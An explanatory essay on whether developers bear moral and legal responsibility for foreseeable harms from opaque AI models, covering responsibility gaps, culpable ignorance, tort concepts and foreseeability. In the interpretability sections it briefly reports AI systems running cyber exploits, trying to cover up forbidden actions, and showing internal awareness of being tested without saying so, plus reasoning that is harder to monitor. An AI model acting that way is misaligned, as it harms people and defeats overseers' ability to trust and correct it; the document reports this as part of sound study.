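# Developers' responsibility for foreseeable harms from opaque AI models

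## What opaque models are and what it means to be responsible for them

An artificial intelligence (AI) model is opaque if nobody, including its developers, can trace its outputs to reasons that people can understand and check. The models behind today's chatbots, coding assistants and image generators are opaque. The companies that train these models sell access to the public and license them to other businesses, which build them into their own products.

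When an opaque AI model harms someone, often no employee of the company that trained it wrote the instruction that led to the harm, and none can fully explain the output. Whether this reduces the company's responsibility is a question for moral philosophy and for tort law, the branch of law under which injured people sue for compensation. The answer depends partly on what developers can and cannot control when they make these models.

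### How a model comes to behave as it does

Ordinary software does what programmers wrote. In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, gives the example of a food delivery app, which lets customers tip the driver because a person programmed that feature. He says his own company's products do not work this way.

The developer of a modern model starts with a neural network, a large set of simple calculating units arranged in connected layers. A number called a weight sets the strength of each connection, and a large model has billions of weights. During training, a procedure runs an example through the network, measures how far the output is from the target, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error on that example before moving to the next one.

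The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts, describes the stages of training. In pre-training, the network processes billions or trillions of pieces of text, images or sound, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. This produces a base model with broad information, which developers then adapt for use in post-training. They train it further on selected examples and apply reinforcement learning, which makes the model more likely to produce outputs similar to those that scored well. The scores may come from people's preferences or, for mathematics and code, from checking whether the answer is correct. Developers typically alternate between post-training and testing until the results meet their specification.

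No one writes the rule by which the finished model will answer a question about, say, a child's fever. Amodei borrows a phrase from his co-founder Chris Olah, that such systems are "grown more than they are built", and compares the work to raising a plant. The grower picks the species and supplies the water, light and trellis, but can't predict the plant's exact shape. The comparison is fair, though it may seem to excuse developers more than it does. A gardener who plants a poisonous hedge beside a playground did not design its leaves, but parents may still ask why he chose that hedge. A developer likewise chooses the data, the rewards, the tests, and when to stop testing and start selling the model.

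The developer also chooses what to put around the model. The *International AI Safety Report* distinguishes a model from a system, which is the finished product people use. For example, GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other software. A system may also include a filter that blocks harmful requests or answers. Engineers can read some of this surrounding code, so a product built on an opaque model usually has parts they can inspect.

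### Three kinds of opacity

People call a model opaque for three reasons, and the remedies differ.

One reason models are opaque is secrecy. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the public and policymakers know little about how companies build, safeguard and test most of the leading models, and they know least about models that companies use only internally. Some developers publish a good deal, but others withhold training data and test results, sometimes with good reason, since disclosure can reveal trade secrets. A company can end this kind of opacity by disclosing the information, either voluntarily or because the law requires it.

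Another source of opacity is lack of expertise. Most customers and most judges would understand little of a developer's training code even if they had it. An expert has to explain it to them, which costs money but is familiar from disputes about medicine and engineering.

The last is that nobody can read the mechanism. The developer holds every weight and employs some of the best specialists in the world, yet Anthropic's research page, the *Transformer Circuits Thread*, says of these models that "nobody really knows how they work internally". Amodei writes that when a model summarises a financial document, its makers cannot say precisely why it picked one word over another, or why it made a mistake. Early research found that a few units in language models responded to one recognisable thing, while the great majority responded to a jumble of unrelated words and concepts. Later tools separated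 out more than 30 million concepts in one mid-sized commercial model, but Amodei thought that even a small model might contain a billion.

How far this still holds is in dispute. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of models, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread the jumble, and that older network designs and weak tools explained most of it. In preliminary audits of an open model, Qwen3-32B, he estimated that roughly 90% of the units had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and only 2–4% remained unexplained. A project he started at OpenAI in 2023 had put the interpretable share at about 1.7%. He calls the new view a working hypothesis. The pseudonymous testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, expects at least some of the work to carry over to the large laboratories'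 models, but points out that outsiders cannot tell because the laboratories do not publish their models' designs.

Google DeepMind and Anthropic have both made their interpretability research less ambitious. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Smith and seven co-authors reported that Google DeepMind's team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to more practical problems. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Jack Lindsey (2026) described a similar move at Anthropic, away from a full account of how models work and towards research that could help safety within 6 to 18 months. These changes do not prove that the original goal is impossible. But even if Cammarata is right, labelling each unit would fall far short of explaining why a model gave a particular person a harmful answer, which is what an injured person would want to know.

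Many current models write out intermediate steps before they give an answer, but this text, known as the chain of thought, is at best a partial record of how they reached it. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2, a recent Anthropic model, is much better than its predecessors at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found the written reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of an earlier model.

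When a model's mechanism is unreadable, neither its developer nor anyone else can tell how it produces an answer, whereas secrecy keeps information only from outsiders. A company may be unable to explain an answer and still have test results showing how often answers of that kind go wrong.

### Developer, deployer, user and bystander

Suppose a company trains a model and sells a chatbot to the public by subscription. It also licenses the model to other firms, including a pharmacy chain that uses it to run an assistant on its website under the pharmacy's name. A father asks the assistant how much cold medicine to give his young daughter. The assistant gives an adult dose, he follows the advice, and the girl is hospitalized.

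The company that trained the model is the developer. The pharmacy chain is the deployer because it used the model in its own service. (For the subscription chatbot, the developer is also the deployer.) The father is the user. His daughter is a bystander, since she didn't type anything or agree to any terms of service.

Brown's (2023) explainer for the Ada Lovelace Institute, *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains*, distinguishes systems that a company builds in-house, systems that a developer builds or adapts for a customer, and systems that use an application programming interface (API) to send requests to a model that another company runs. A single firm can be both a developer and a customer. In one of Brown's examples, a company develops a tool that checks lung X-rays for signs of cancer and buys in a voice recognition model so that doctors can dictate their comments.

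Opinions differ on which party has the most control. Alexandra Frye, a consultant on responsible AI, argues in *Black Boxes, Clear Duties*, published on the American Philosophical Association's blog, that in business uses the deployer typically decides the goals, the guardrails, the monitoring and how problems reach a human. This is partly true of the pharmacy, which decided to let the assistant discuss doses and could have sent every such question to a pharmacist. But it could not retrain the model, and it may never have seen the developer's test results on medical errors. Brown warns that small firms in particular may lack the power, access or capability to deal with every risk, and that deployers need information from further up the supply chain and a way to report faults back. A licence that passed all the risk to the pharmacy would make it bear some risks that the developer is better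 able to reduce.

### Causing, being to blame, answering and paying

"Who is responsible for the girl's injury?" can mean several things. Much of the writing on responsibility for AI starts from the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart's list of the word's senses, which *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023) adapts to AI. That paper holds that an AI system, which is neither a legal person nor a moral agent, can have tasks but no duties. "The chatbot did it" may therefore correctly state a cause without settling which people or companies should answer for the result.

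In the broadest sense, being responsible for a harm means causing it. The developer, the pharmacy and the father all contributed to the overdose. *What's my role?* (2024), a study of safety-critical AI, notes that most accounts treat causing a harm as necessary but not sufficient for moral responsibility. The father gave the medicine, but few people would blame him for trusting a pharmacy.

A person or company is to blame only if they were at fault. The usual conditions, which Frye takes from a synthesis by Matthew Da Silva, are control over what happened, knowledge of the relevant facts and a reasonable alternative. Opacity makes it less clear that a developer had the relevant knowledge, so a developer that wants to escape blame will naturally start by arguing that it didn't.

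Anyone who has to answer for a harm owes somebody an account of it. The Edinburgh Declaration on Responsibility for Responsible AI, which *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022) applies to military teams of people and machines, treats responsibility as a relation, so a company is responsible to someone as well as for something. The developer might owe the girl's family an explanation of what it tested and what it told the pharmacy, even if the explanation clears it of fault. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci likewise separate culpability from moral and public accountability. In a "responsibility gap", where a machine causes harm and nobody seems to meet the conditions for blame, somebody may still have a duty to explain what happened.

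Someone who is legally liable may have to pay, obey a court order or be punished. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* treats a causal contribution as a condition of legal liability, but *What's my role?* observes that the law can hold someone vicariously responsible without one. The standard example is an employer who has to pay for an employee's careless driving. Most claims do require a causal contribution, but vicarious liability matters for companies because they act only through the people who work for them.

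Both papers also include role responsibility, which concerns whose job it was. In this case, it depends on whether anyone at the developer or the pharmacy already had the job of checking answers about children's doses when the father opened the website. Some of these jobs are legal duties.

### The basic legal terms

A duty of care is a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions against harming others. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) explains that in United States law everyone owes this duty by default to anyone their activities foreseeably put at risk of injury or property damage. A contract can sometimes limit the duty but does not create it, so the developer could owe the daughter a duty even though she had no agreement with it.

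Negligence means causing harm by failing to take reasonable care where a duty of care exists. To win, a claimant must prove, among other things, that the carelessness caused the injury. More skilled people are held to a higher standard of care. *Operational Agency* (2026) argues for the standard of a "reasonable AI developer", meaning a prudent expert in the field. Under that standard, a company could not defend itself by showing that it knew no more than the general public about how models fail.

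Strict liability holds people responsible for harm without proof that they were careless. American courts apply it to certain abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in populated areas or keeping wild animals, and van der Merwe and colleagues say the courts are reluctant to add to the list. Product liability holds makers responsible for harm caused by their defective products. Van der Merwe and colleagues describe it as a mixture of strict rules and rules much like negligence, in proportions that vary by state, though lawyers often call it strict.

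Foreseeable harm is harm of a kind that a reasonable developer would have anticipated before it happened. Whether a harm counts as foreseeable therefore depends on how broadly its kind is described. Nobody could have predicted this answer to this father, but a developer could well have predicted that a chatbot would sometimes state a wrong dose with complete confidence. In a lawsuit, the plaintiff will describe the harm broadly and the developer will describe it narrowly. Van der Merwe and colleagues call foreseeability "a somewhat nebulous and pliable concept", because judges sometimes declare an injury unforeseeable when they think it unfair to make the defendant pay. Still, Frye names discrimination, fabrication, over-reliance and leaks of private information as widely documented, which makes them hard to present as surprises. For harms that really are surprises, Frye follows the business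 ethicist Daryl Koehn in arguing that the company deserves less blame but still has to repair the damage quickly, communicate openly, compensate fairly and fix the cause.

In the pharmacy case, the first question is what the developer could have foreseen about wrong doses, given what it and other experts knew at the time of release. The second is what it did about the risk, whether through training, testing, filters or a warning to the pharmacy. The third is who else can check the evidence on both points, since the developer holds most of it.

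## Whether opacity excuses the developer

When a model's output hurts someone, a developer that cannot explain the output can argue in its defence that it did not choose that output and could not have known about it. The defence rests on two of the usual conditions for blame, control and knowledge, which go back to Aristotle. For example, a bus passenger who falls onto someone when the driver brakes lacks control, and a nurse who injects the wrong drug from a mislabelled vial, with no reason to doubt the label, lacks knowledge.

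### The argument for a responsibility gap

In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines undermine both conditions for blame, knowledge and control. The manufacturer of an ordinary machine specifies how it behaves in normal use and is responsible if it behaves otherwise. An operator who ignores the manual is responsible for the result. But nobody writes the detailed rules that a learning machine follows, and some machines learn by trial and error where they work, so they inevitably make mistakes there. The manufacturer can neither predict everything such a machine will do nor step in each time to correct it. Matthias concluded that society must either give up these machines, which he thought unrealistic, or accept that for some harms nobody meets the conditions for blame.

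Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have signalled their surrender, and asked whom a court could try for the war crime. The programmers may have warned the army about the system's limits, and they will not have predicted every choice it makes. Sparrow thought blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. The commanding officer ordered the mission but not the attack. Punishing the aircraft would be pointless because it cannot suffer. Since a just war requires that somebody can answer for such deaths, he concluded that armies should not use these weapons.

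Sparrow treated the responsibility gap as a reason not to deploy the machine, and Matthias at least raised that option. Neither philosopher offered the gap as an excuse for manufacturers. A developer that sells an unpredictable model and then cites the gap in its own defence omits this part of their argument.

Today's chatbots also differ from the machines Matthias had in mind. The developer usually fixes a model's weights before release, so it can test the same model it will sell. Sparrow's comparison with parents understates the programmer's responsibility, since a developer can test thousands of copies of a model and a parent has no equivalent. Testing cannot cover every conversation, but the developer can act on the results before release.

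### Many hands

Blame for software failures could be hard to assign long before neural networks were common. In *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996), Helen Nissenbaum called this "the problem of many hands", a phrase from the political theorist Dennis Thompson. When many people contribute to a harm, there may be no single person who both caused it and was at fault. One of her examples was the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. Programmers made errors, engineers relied on software in place of the mechanical safety locks of earlier models, and the manufacturer responded badly to the first complaints.

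The same thing can happen with an opaque model. One team collects the data, another designs the rewards, a third tests for medical errors and a manager sets the release date. Each may have done a passable job by their own standards. Nissenbaum thought that responsibility remained, and called for explicit standards of care in software and strict liability for those who sell it to consumers.

Another reply is to hold the company responsible as a whole. *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, 2022) uses "developers" in this way, for collective agents, mainly corporations, that include programmers and executives. In *Group Agency* (2011), Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that an organisation with its own procedures for forming judgements and acting on them can be fit to be held responsible. Some philosophers disagree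 and think only the individual members can be to blame. Even if List and Pettit are right, the problem returns between companies, because the pharmacy chain and the developer can each blame the other. But a company can at least keep track of what its own teams know and assign someone to test for dangerous doses.

### Philosophers who doubt the gap

In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), Daniel Tigard argues that people who believe in the gap have considered too few of the ways we hold one another responsible. He draws on David Shoemaker, who distinguishes between judging someone's character, demanding their reasons, and holding them to account with anger or sanctions. Even if the developer of the pharmacy's model neither intended the girl's overdose nor could have predicted it, her parents can still demand its reasons for testing and selling the model as it did.

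Tigard even allows that people might, in a limited sense, hold the machine itself to account. This faces an objection, which Lima and colleagues report from other scholars, that it is meaningless to punish a system that cannot suffer or carry guilt. His argument also leaves a narrower gap, because there is still nobody to blame if the parents get full answers and find no fault in them.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Responsibility Gaps* (2022), Peter Königs asks why a responsibility gap would matter. He says that those who believe in the gap have not made clear when it arises, and he answers the two worries about it that he considers most important: that it will have bad consequences, and that it violates the rules of war. For commercial products, the first worry is the relevant one. Companies that nobody can blame might take less care, but a legislature can give them a reason to be careful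 by making them pay for harm whether or not anyone was at fault. Payment may not satisfy people who want to see a wrongdoer punished. In *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016), John Danaher warned that such people may turn on a scapegoat if they have no proper target.

Lima and colleagues mention that some car manufacturers have offered to close the gap themselves by pledging to take responsibility for accidents caused by their self-driving cars. This resembles a proposal by Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens that a person of high standing could accept responsibility for a military robot in advance. Such arrangements are a sensible way to compensate victims, but they depend on somebody volunteering. A company that has promised to pay may also have done nothing wrong, depending partly on why it was ignorant.

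### Culpable ignorance

Ignorance excuses people only if they are not to blame for being ignorant. In *Culpable Ignorance* (1983), the philosopher Holly Smith describes a doctor who damages a premature baby's eyes by giving it too much oxygen. He meant well and did not know about the danger, but he would have known if he had read the latest issue of his medical journal. If he is to blame, it is because he had earlier failed to read it. Philosophers disagree about whether he is then to blame for the injury or only for not reading.

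A developer that never tests its model on questions about children's medicines is in a similar position. To trace blame back to that decision, the girl's parents would have to show that leaving out the test was wrong, given how little it would have cost and how serious the possible harm was, and that the test would probably have revealed errors of this kind. Neglecting to test for medical errors does not make a company culpable for a flaw in the model's legal advice.

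Gideon Rosen raised a difficulty for this approach in *Skepticism about Moral Responsibility* (2004). The doctor's failure to read may itself have come from ignorance, for example because he sincerely believed the journal could wait. We then have to ask whether he was to blame for that belief, for whatever led to it, and so on. Rosen thought the chain could end only in an act the person knew to be wrong at the time, and that we can rarely be confident of finding one. William FitzPatrick replied in 2008 that people can be to blame for ignorance without such an act, if they could reasonably have been expected to correct it and failed to because of vices such as laziness or arrogance.

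Rosen's objection has some force in the case of a single engineer, who may honestly have thought that dosing questions were another team's job. It has less force for a company that had the money and experts to find out, and that may have gained from not looking. FitzPatrick's standard also fits how people ordinarily judge professionals. We expect a bridge builder to survey the ground, and we would blame him for skipping the survey even if he didn't think that was wrong.

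Nobody can investigate everything, however. On the Blog of the APA, Frye uses Torsten Wilholt's distinction between conscious ignorance, which covers what we know we don't know, and opaque ignorance, which covers what we cannot yet imagine. ("Opaque" here describes the ignorance, not the model.) Conscious ignorance can guide research, because people who know what they don't know can design tests to investigate it. Her list of known unknowns in AI includes how systems fail when conditions differ from their training data, and the new risks from automation changing how people behave. She infers that companies have a duty to anticipate such problems, monitor for them and respond.

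The inference is sound for risks that are specific enough to test for. It is too broad if the known unknown is only that the model might do something harmful, because every developer knows that and no set of tests could rule it out. The developer of the pharmacy's model could have asked it several thousand questions about children's doses and had pharmacists check a sample of the answers. But it could not have prepared for a kind of failure that no researcher or user had yet thought of. Such ignorance still excuses a developer from blame, though this excuse covers fewer failures as more are reported.

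### Opacity as a design choice

The replies so far accept that the model is opaque and ask what its developer should have done about it. A more radical reply is that the developer made it opaque. This reply builds on *Deconstructing Design Decisions* (2024), a law review article by Andrew Selbst, Suresh Venkatasubramanian and Elizabeth Kumar. Abungu (2026), in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, quotes their remark that in stories about technological harm the black box "is usually the villain", and gives several examples from legal scholarship. Yavar Bathaee asks how anyone could expect a reasonable person to foresee what a system's own builders could not. Yaniv Benhamou and Justine Ferland argue that if nobody can predict all the ways a system may cause harm, nobody can know which precautions would be enough.

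Selbst and his co-authors start from abstraction, a basic technique of engineering. Engineers abstract a component by specifying only its inputs, its outputs and the relation between them. Their example is a coffee machine, which takes in water and beans and produces coffee. The engineer's definition of the problem excludes where the water and beans come from. By drawing the boundary there, the engineer also makes an implicit claim about who is responsible for the beans. Selbst and his co-authors want courts to examine such claims rather than accept them as technical facts.

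Abungu, a legal researcher at Cambridge and the Institute for Law and AI, applies this to autonomous AI agents, which are systems that carry out many steps of a task with little or no human supervision. His argument runs as follows:

1. Engineers decide what to specify and what to leave out, and they usually decide on grounds such as efficiency, marketing and existing legal requirements.
2. A developer that trains a large neural network specifies a mathematical target and lets the training procedure find whatever rules meet it. This is an abstraction choice: the developer has left the rules to a learned system that no one inspects in detail.
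3. The developer could have used something more transparent, such as a decision tree, a rule-based system or a shallow neural network. It did not, because these are less accurate or harder to scale.
4. Autonomy comes about in the same way. With reinforcement learning, the developer specifies a reward and leaves the model to find a strategy, so it gives up the ability to say what the model will do in every situation.
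5. Opacity and unpredictability are therefore products of the developer's decisions, and it would be unfair to let the developer escape liability by pointing to them.

He concludes that courts should relax the test of foreseeability in favour of people whom such agents injure.

The first two steps are hard to dispute. Developers also give models autonomy on purpose, since customers pay for agents that finish a job without constant help. Abungu considers the objection that opacity comes from the systems' intrinsic complexity and not from abstraction. He answers that more reflective abstraction could reduce opacity significantly, but he does not say how or by how much. Another objection is that developers spend heavily on interpretability research, and he replies that this work is reactive and secondary to performance. Others might say that the whole industry builds models this way, which suggests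 that the practice is reasonable, but he points out that courts have sometimes found an industry's customs careless.

The third step is the weakest. No decision tree can summarise a contract or debug a program, and nobody has built a fully interpretable model that matches the leading language models. Abungu himself later writes that the choices that produce opacity "are the reason the technology functions as it does". If so, a developer could not have removed the opacity and kept the product. Even a small model can be opaque. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) studied a language model with one layer, far fewer than the leading models have, and still had to break it down into more interpretable parts before they could analyse its weights. One obstacle is that large weights can connect parts that never interact on real text, and so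 appear to serve a function they do not.

The fairness claim in the last step does not depend on the third. Anyone who chooses to use something powerful that they don't understand, and who profits from it, has a weak case for leaving the losses with the people it injures, even if nothing better understood would have done the job. This supports a duty to answer for the harm and perhaps to pay compensation, but that is less than blame. Blaming the developer requires showing that choosing the opaque model was wrong, which depends on what else was available for the task.

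### Where simpler models do as well

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models* (2019) that developers could use interpretable models instead of opaque ones for many important decisions. She wrote that for structured data with meaningful features, such as a table of patients' ages, test results and diagnoses, there is often no significant difference in accuracy between complex models and much simpler ones. At least for such data, she rejected the widespread assumption that interpretable models must be less accurate.

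Rudin's best-known example concerned COMPAS, a commercial system that American courts used to estimate whether a defendant would be arrested again. Its formula was a trade secret. Her group produced a one-sentence rule that predicts a new arrest within two years if the person is a man aged 18 to 20, or is 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, or has more than three previous offences, and otherwise predicts none. It was about as accurate as COMPAS on data from Broward County, Florida. The rule may be unfair, since it treats young men more harshly, but a defendant can see this and object.

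Rudin also criticised adding explanations to opaque models after the fact. If an explanation matched the model perfectly, it would be the model, and nobody would need the original. An explanation simple enough to be useful must therefore be wrong in some cases, and the person reading it cannot tell which.

Her argument still holds for the tasks it was about, such as credit scoring, bail and many medical risk scores. A company that uses an opaque model for one of these, when a readable model would do as well, has chosen opacity and gained little for its customers. The argument does not apply to open-ended language tasks, where the inputs are not a table of meaningful features. A readable model would be less capable at these tasks, so the developer can at least offer a justification for using an opaque one.

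Many products combine tasks that need a language model with tasks that don't. The pharmacy's assistant needs one to understand a father's question, but not to work out the dose. Ordinary software can look up the drug and the child's weight in a table that a pharmacist has checked, and refuse to answer if the weight is missing. If the developer marketed its model for medical advice and let it work out the dose, the lack of an interpretable language model would not excuse the developer, because that task does not require a language model.

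### What developers can now see inside their models

Interpretability research has also changed since Rudin wrote. Google DeepMind and Anthropic no longer treat a complete account of their models as the main goal, but their researchers can find out a good deal about particular behaviours. In his December 2026 update on Anthropic's work, Lindsey attributes the change partly to serious unwanted behaviour by AI systems, including cyber exploits against real people and systems and attempts to cover up forbidden actions. His team now investigates the causes of such incidents, often by examining what was happening inside the model when it acted.

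One of the newer tools translates a model's activations into ordinary language. Activations are the long lists of numbers a model produces as it processes text, and they mean nothing to a human reader. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one copy of a model to turn an activation into a written description and another to turn the description back into the activation, with higher rewards for closer reconstructions. They used the method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release and found cases in which the model's activations indicated that it was being tested, although its written output did not mention this.

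The training rewards accurate reconstruction but does not directly reward true descriptions, so a description can read well and still mislead. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their findings with other methods. Lindsey reports that Anthropic runs monitors based on such tools on its products, but does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a main defence. Simple methods sometimes do better than elaborate ones. In Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet, for example, adjusting the activations directly was more effective than complex techniques (Nanda, 2025, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*).

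Cammarata's work bears more directly on whether opacity is a choice. When he and his colleagues first studied InceptionV1, an older image-recognition network, they could interpret almost none of the units in its last layer. He now reports that after some ordinary changes to the architecture, with the same training data and model size, 99–100% of the units in that layer are easily interpretable. Engineers had introduced those changes to help networks learn better, and the gain in legibility was accidental. This supports Abungu's view that design affects how opaque a model is, but casts doubt on his assumption that a more legible model must perform worse. However, InceptionV1 is an image classifier, and the result may not carry over to chatbots, which are very different.

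No complete theory explains how opaque models work, but developers have partial tools for studying them. When a model does something harmful, its developer can often use these tools to learn part of the reason. "Nobody can know why" is therefore a weaker defence in 2026 than it was in 2019, particularly from the large companies that built the tools. Outside investigators usually need access to the model's weights, which most of these companies do not give them.

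### The choices that remain

Even if a developer could not have built an equally capable interpretable model, it still made other decisions that affected the risk, including how large to make the model. Abungu cites research showing that some abilities appear suddenly once models reach a certain scale. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that many of these jumps come from the way researchers score the tests. In either case, a developer that trains a larger model should expect it to do things the last one could not, and should not rely on the last model's test results.

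The developer also decides how much the model can do on its own. Abungu uses a scale by Margaret Mitchell and colleagues that runs from level 0, a system with no influence over what a program does, to level 4, a system that writes and runs its own code without human prompting. At level 3, a person sets the goal and the system decides how and when to act. Engineers turn a language model into this kind of agent by giving it memory, tools and a loop for planning its next step. The model could be equally opaque in a chatbot and an agent, but an error in a chatbot's reply can do no harm until somebody acts on it. In one of Abungu's hypothetical cases, an agent that controls a home switches on the stove while the resident is asleep, and nobody has the chance to stop it.

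The setting matters too, but the developer shares control over it with its customers. In Abungu's other case, a hospital lets an agent assign operating rooms, and as a result a heart patient waits too long and dies. The hospital chose to use the agent this way, but the developer decided whether to advertise it for hospitals, whether its terms allowed such use, and what to tell the hospital about the agent's errors. A developer that publishes its weights for anyone to download chooses to give up most of this control.

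The decision to release an opaque model does not by itself put the developer at fault, since any manufacturer could have avoided any accident by selling nothing. Medicine has a more useful standard. Doctors have used general anaesthetics since the 1840s, and nobody considers an anaesthetist negligent because scientists still do not fully understand how the drugs work. Patients can expect that someone has tested the drug, that the dose is within known limits, and that a trained person is watching while they are unconscious. By this standard, an opaque model is not wrongful in itself, but its opacity makes testing and supervision more important because the developer cannot rely on understanding how the model works.

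### Whether explanations shift the blame

Lima and colleagues argue that better explanations could make it harder to hold developers responsible. They are concerned with explanations that a system gives after a decision, such as which fact about an applicant counted most. They start from T.M. Scanlon's view that blame is a response to a person's reasons. A system that seems to give reasons may therefore look like something people can blame, and may also appear more capable and deliberate than one that gives none. This draws attention away from the company that built it.

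People affected by a decision may also be blamed for it. If a lender's system tells an applicant that she would have got the loan with a higher income, the explanation suggests that she controlled the outcome. But Lima and colleagues argue that such explanations are often nonsensical and give people no real control. Designers decide what an explanation includes, so they could use it to scapegoat the system or the applicant.

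The evidence for this shift is thin. Lima and colleagues cite experiments in which people blamed AI systems for harm, including one in which participants blamed an AI system and human judges about equally for bail decisions. But these results show that people blame machines whether or not the machines explain themselves. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha tested the effect of explanations in three studies with 1,153 participants (*Blaming Humans and Machines*, 2023). Explainability made no difference to how much participants blamed the system, its developers or its users. Participants blamed designers and users more when they thought the outcome was unfair or harmful.

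These were reactions from members of the public, and a jury that has listened to a company's lawyers for a week might respond differently. The original worry could still prove right in individual cases. Suppose the pharmacy's assistant had come with an explanation that the father received an adult dose because he never typed in his daughter's age. That might be accurate, and a jury could easily blame him because of it, even though the developer and the pharmacy let the assistant answer without asking how old the patient was.

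## How a harm becomes foreseeable, and to whom

Because foreseeability depends on how broadly one describes a harm, the same accident can look either predictable or unforeseeable.

### One death described three ways

One night in March 2018, a car that Uber was testing in self-driving mode hit and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a wide road, some distance from the nearest crossing. Whether Uber could have foreseen the harm depends on how specifically the harm is described.

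Nobody could have foreseen the exact output. The software labelled Herzberg in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and each change of label disrupted its prediction of her path. But the kind of failure was foreseeable. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigated the crash and found that the system's design made no allowance for people crossing the road away from marked crossings, which every driver knows they do. The kind of injury was also foreseeable, since the risk of a car hitting a pedestrian was known before computers existed.

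Uber has an excuse under the first description and looks careless under the second. Under the third, the harm was foreseeable, but the same is true of every car ever sold, so that description doesn't help us judge Uber's conduct.

Rane, in *The Foreseeability Paradox* (2026), shows how far a company could push the narrow description. Suppose the car hit a red-headed jaywalker because its training data included jaywalkers but none with red hair. If the company could say that nobody should expect it to know about red-headed jaywalkers, it could make any accident unforeseeable by adding enough detail to the description.

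Precautions offer a sensible way to decide how specifically a harm must be foreseeable. Nobody could have guarded against that exact sequence of labels, and the only complete protection against cars hitting pedestrians is to have no cars. But Uber could have had people walk across a test track away from the crossing to see how the car responded. That would probably have exposed the actual fault. It might have missed the fault in Rane's example if none of the testers had red hair, and the company would then have a better excuse. Still, developers know that trained models pick up on irrelevant details, so a careful developer would vary the testers' appearance.

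Judges struggled to decide what counts as foreseeable long before AI. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workmen left paraffin lamps beside an open manhole in Edinburgh. A lamp fell in while two boys were playing there, and the vapour exploded and burned one of them badly. Nobody would have predicted an explosion, but the House of Lords held that it was enough that burns from a lamp were foreseeable. Soon afterwards, in *Doughty v Turner*, a cover slipped into a vat of molten chemicals, which erupted a minute or two later and burned a factory worker. The Court of Appeal ruled against the worker because it thought the factory could have foreseen a splash but not an eruption. Both claimants were burned, but the judges described the first accident broadly and the second narrowly, and it is hard to say why.

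Abungu expects developers of AI agents to argue, much as the factory did, that the specific causal pathway was too novel or complex to foresee. That argument will sometimes have merit. *Bridging the Gap Between Tort Law and Unforeseeable AI Errors*, a 2026 conference paper, argues that AI systems make unusual errors, some of them truly unforeseeable, and that this causes many of the difficulties in applying tort law to them. It proposes basing liability on the reason for the failure, which would require developers to keep better track of how they built a system. That would help when someone can find the reason, but otherwise a court would still have to choose how to describe what happened.

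Sympathy may affect how foreseeable people judge a harm to be. Rane cites psychological research in which people rated a harm as more foreseeable when the victim was vulnerable, such as a child.

### Where foresight comes from

A developer can learn what its model may do wrong from its own tests, usage data, earlier incidents, published research and its staff.

Tests can reveal behaviour that nobody would have guessed. In 2025 Anthropic put one of its models in charge of a small office shop. An employee asked for a tungsten cube, and the model began to stock metal cubes alongside the snacks. Rane uses the episode to show how strange AI behaviour can be, but Anthropic ran the experiment to discover such behaviour. Afterwards, the company could foresee that a model with a budget might spend it on items a customer had requested on a whim.

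Usage data show how people use a model, which may differ from what the developer intended. A company that runs its own chatbot can find out how many people ask it about medicines, but a developer that publishes a model's weights for download sees almost nothing of how people then use it.

Earlier incidents help make a harm foreseeable to a developer, even if they involved a competitor's product. In 2023, news outlets reported that a Belgian man had killed himself after a chatbot allegedly encouraged him to sacrifice himself for the climate. After those reports, developers of similar chatbots could hardly claim that they couldn't have imagined such a death.

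Some harms are foreseeable from research done decades earlier. In the 1960s the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist, and found that people confided in it. A company that sells AI companions today can foresee from this work that its customers may become attached to them.

Staff warnings are often the most specific, because staff can identify a fault in a particular model before it hurts anyone. But the engineer who notices the fault may have no authority to stop the release, and the warning may never reach a manager who does.

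A harm that a developer could not reasonably have foreseen in January may be foreseeable in June because of a test result or a news story in between. If the developer is still selling the model in June, we should judge the developer by what it could have known in June.

### A rare event among 800 million users

A developer with a very large number of users can foresee harms that would be too rare for anyone else to expect. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that about 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning. The company had announced earlier that month that ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users, according to ABC7 News' *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly* (2025). The multiplication is simple:

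0.0015 × 800,000,000 = 1,200,000 people a week

The chance for any one user is about 1 in 670, which works out to an average of about 7,000 people an hour across all the company's users.

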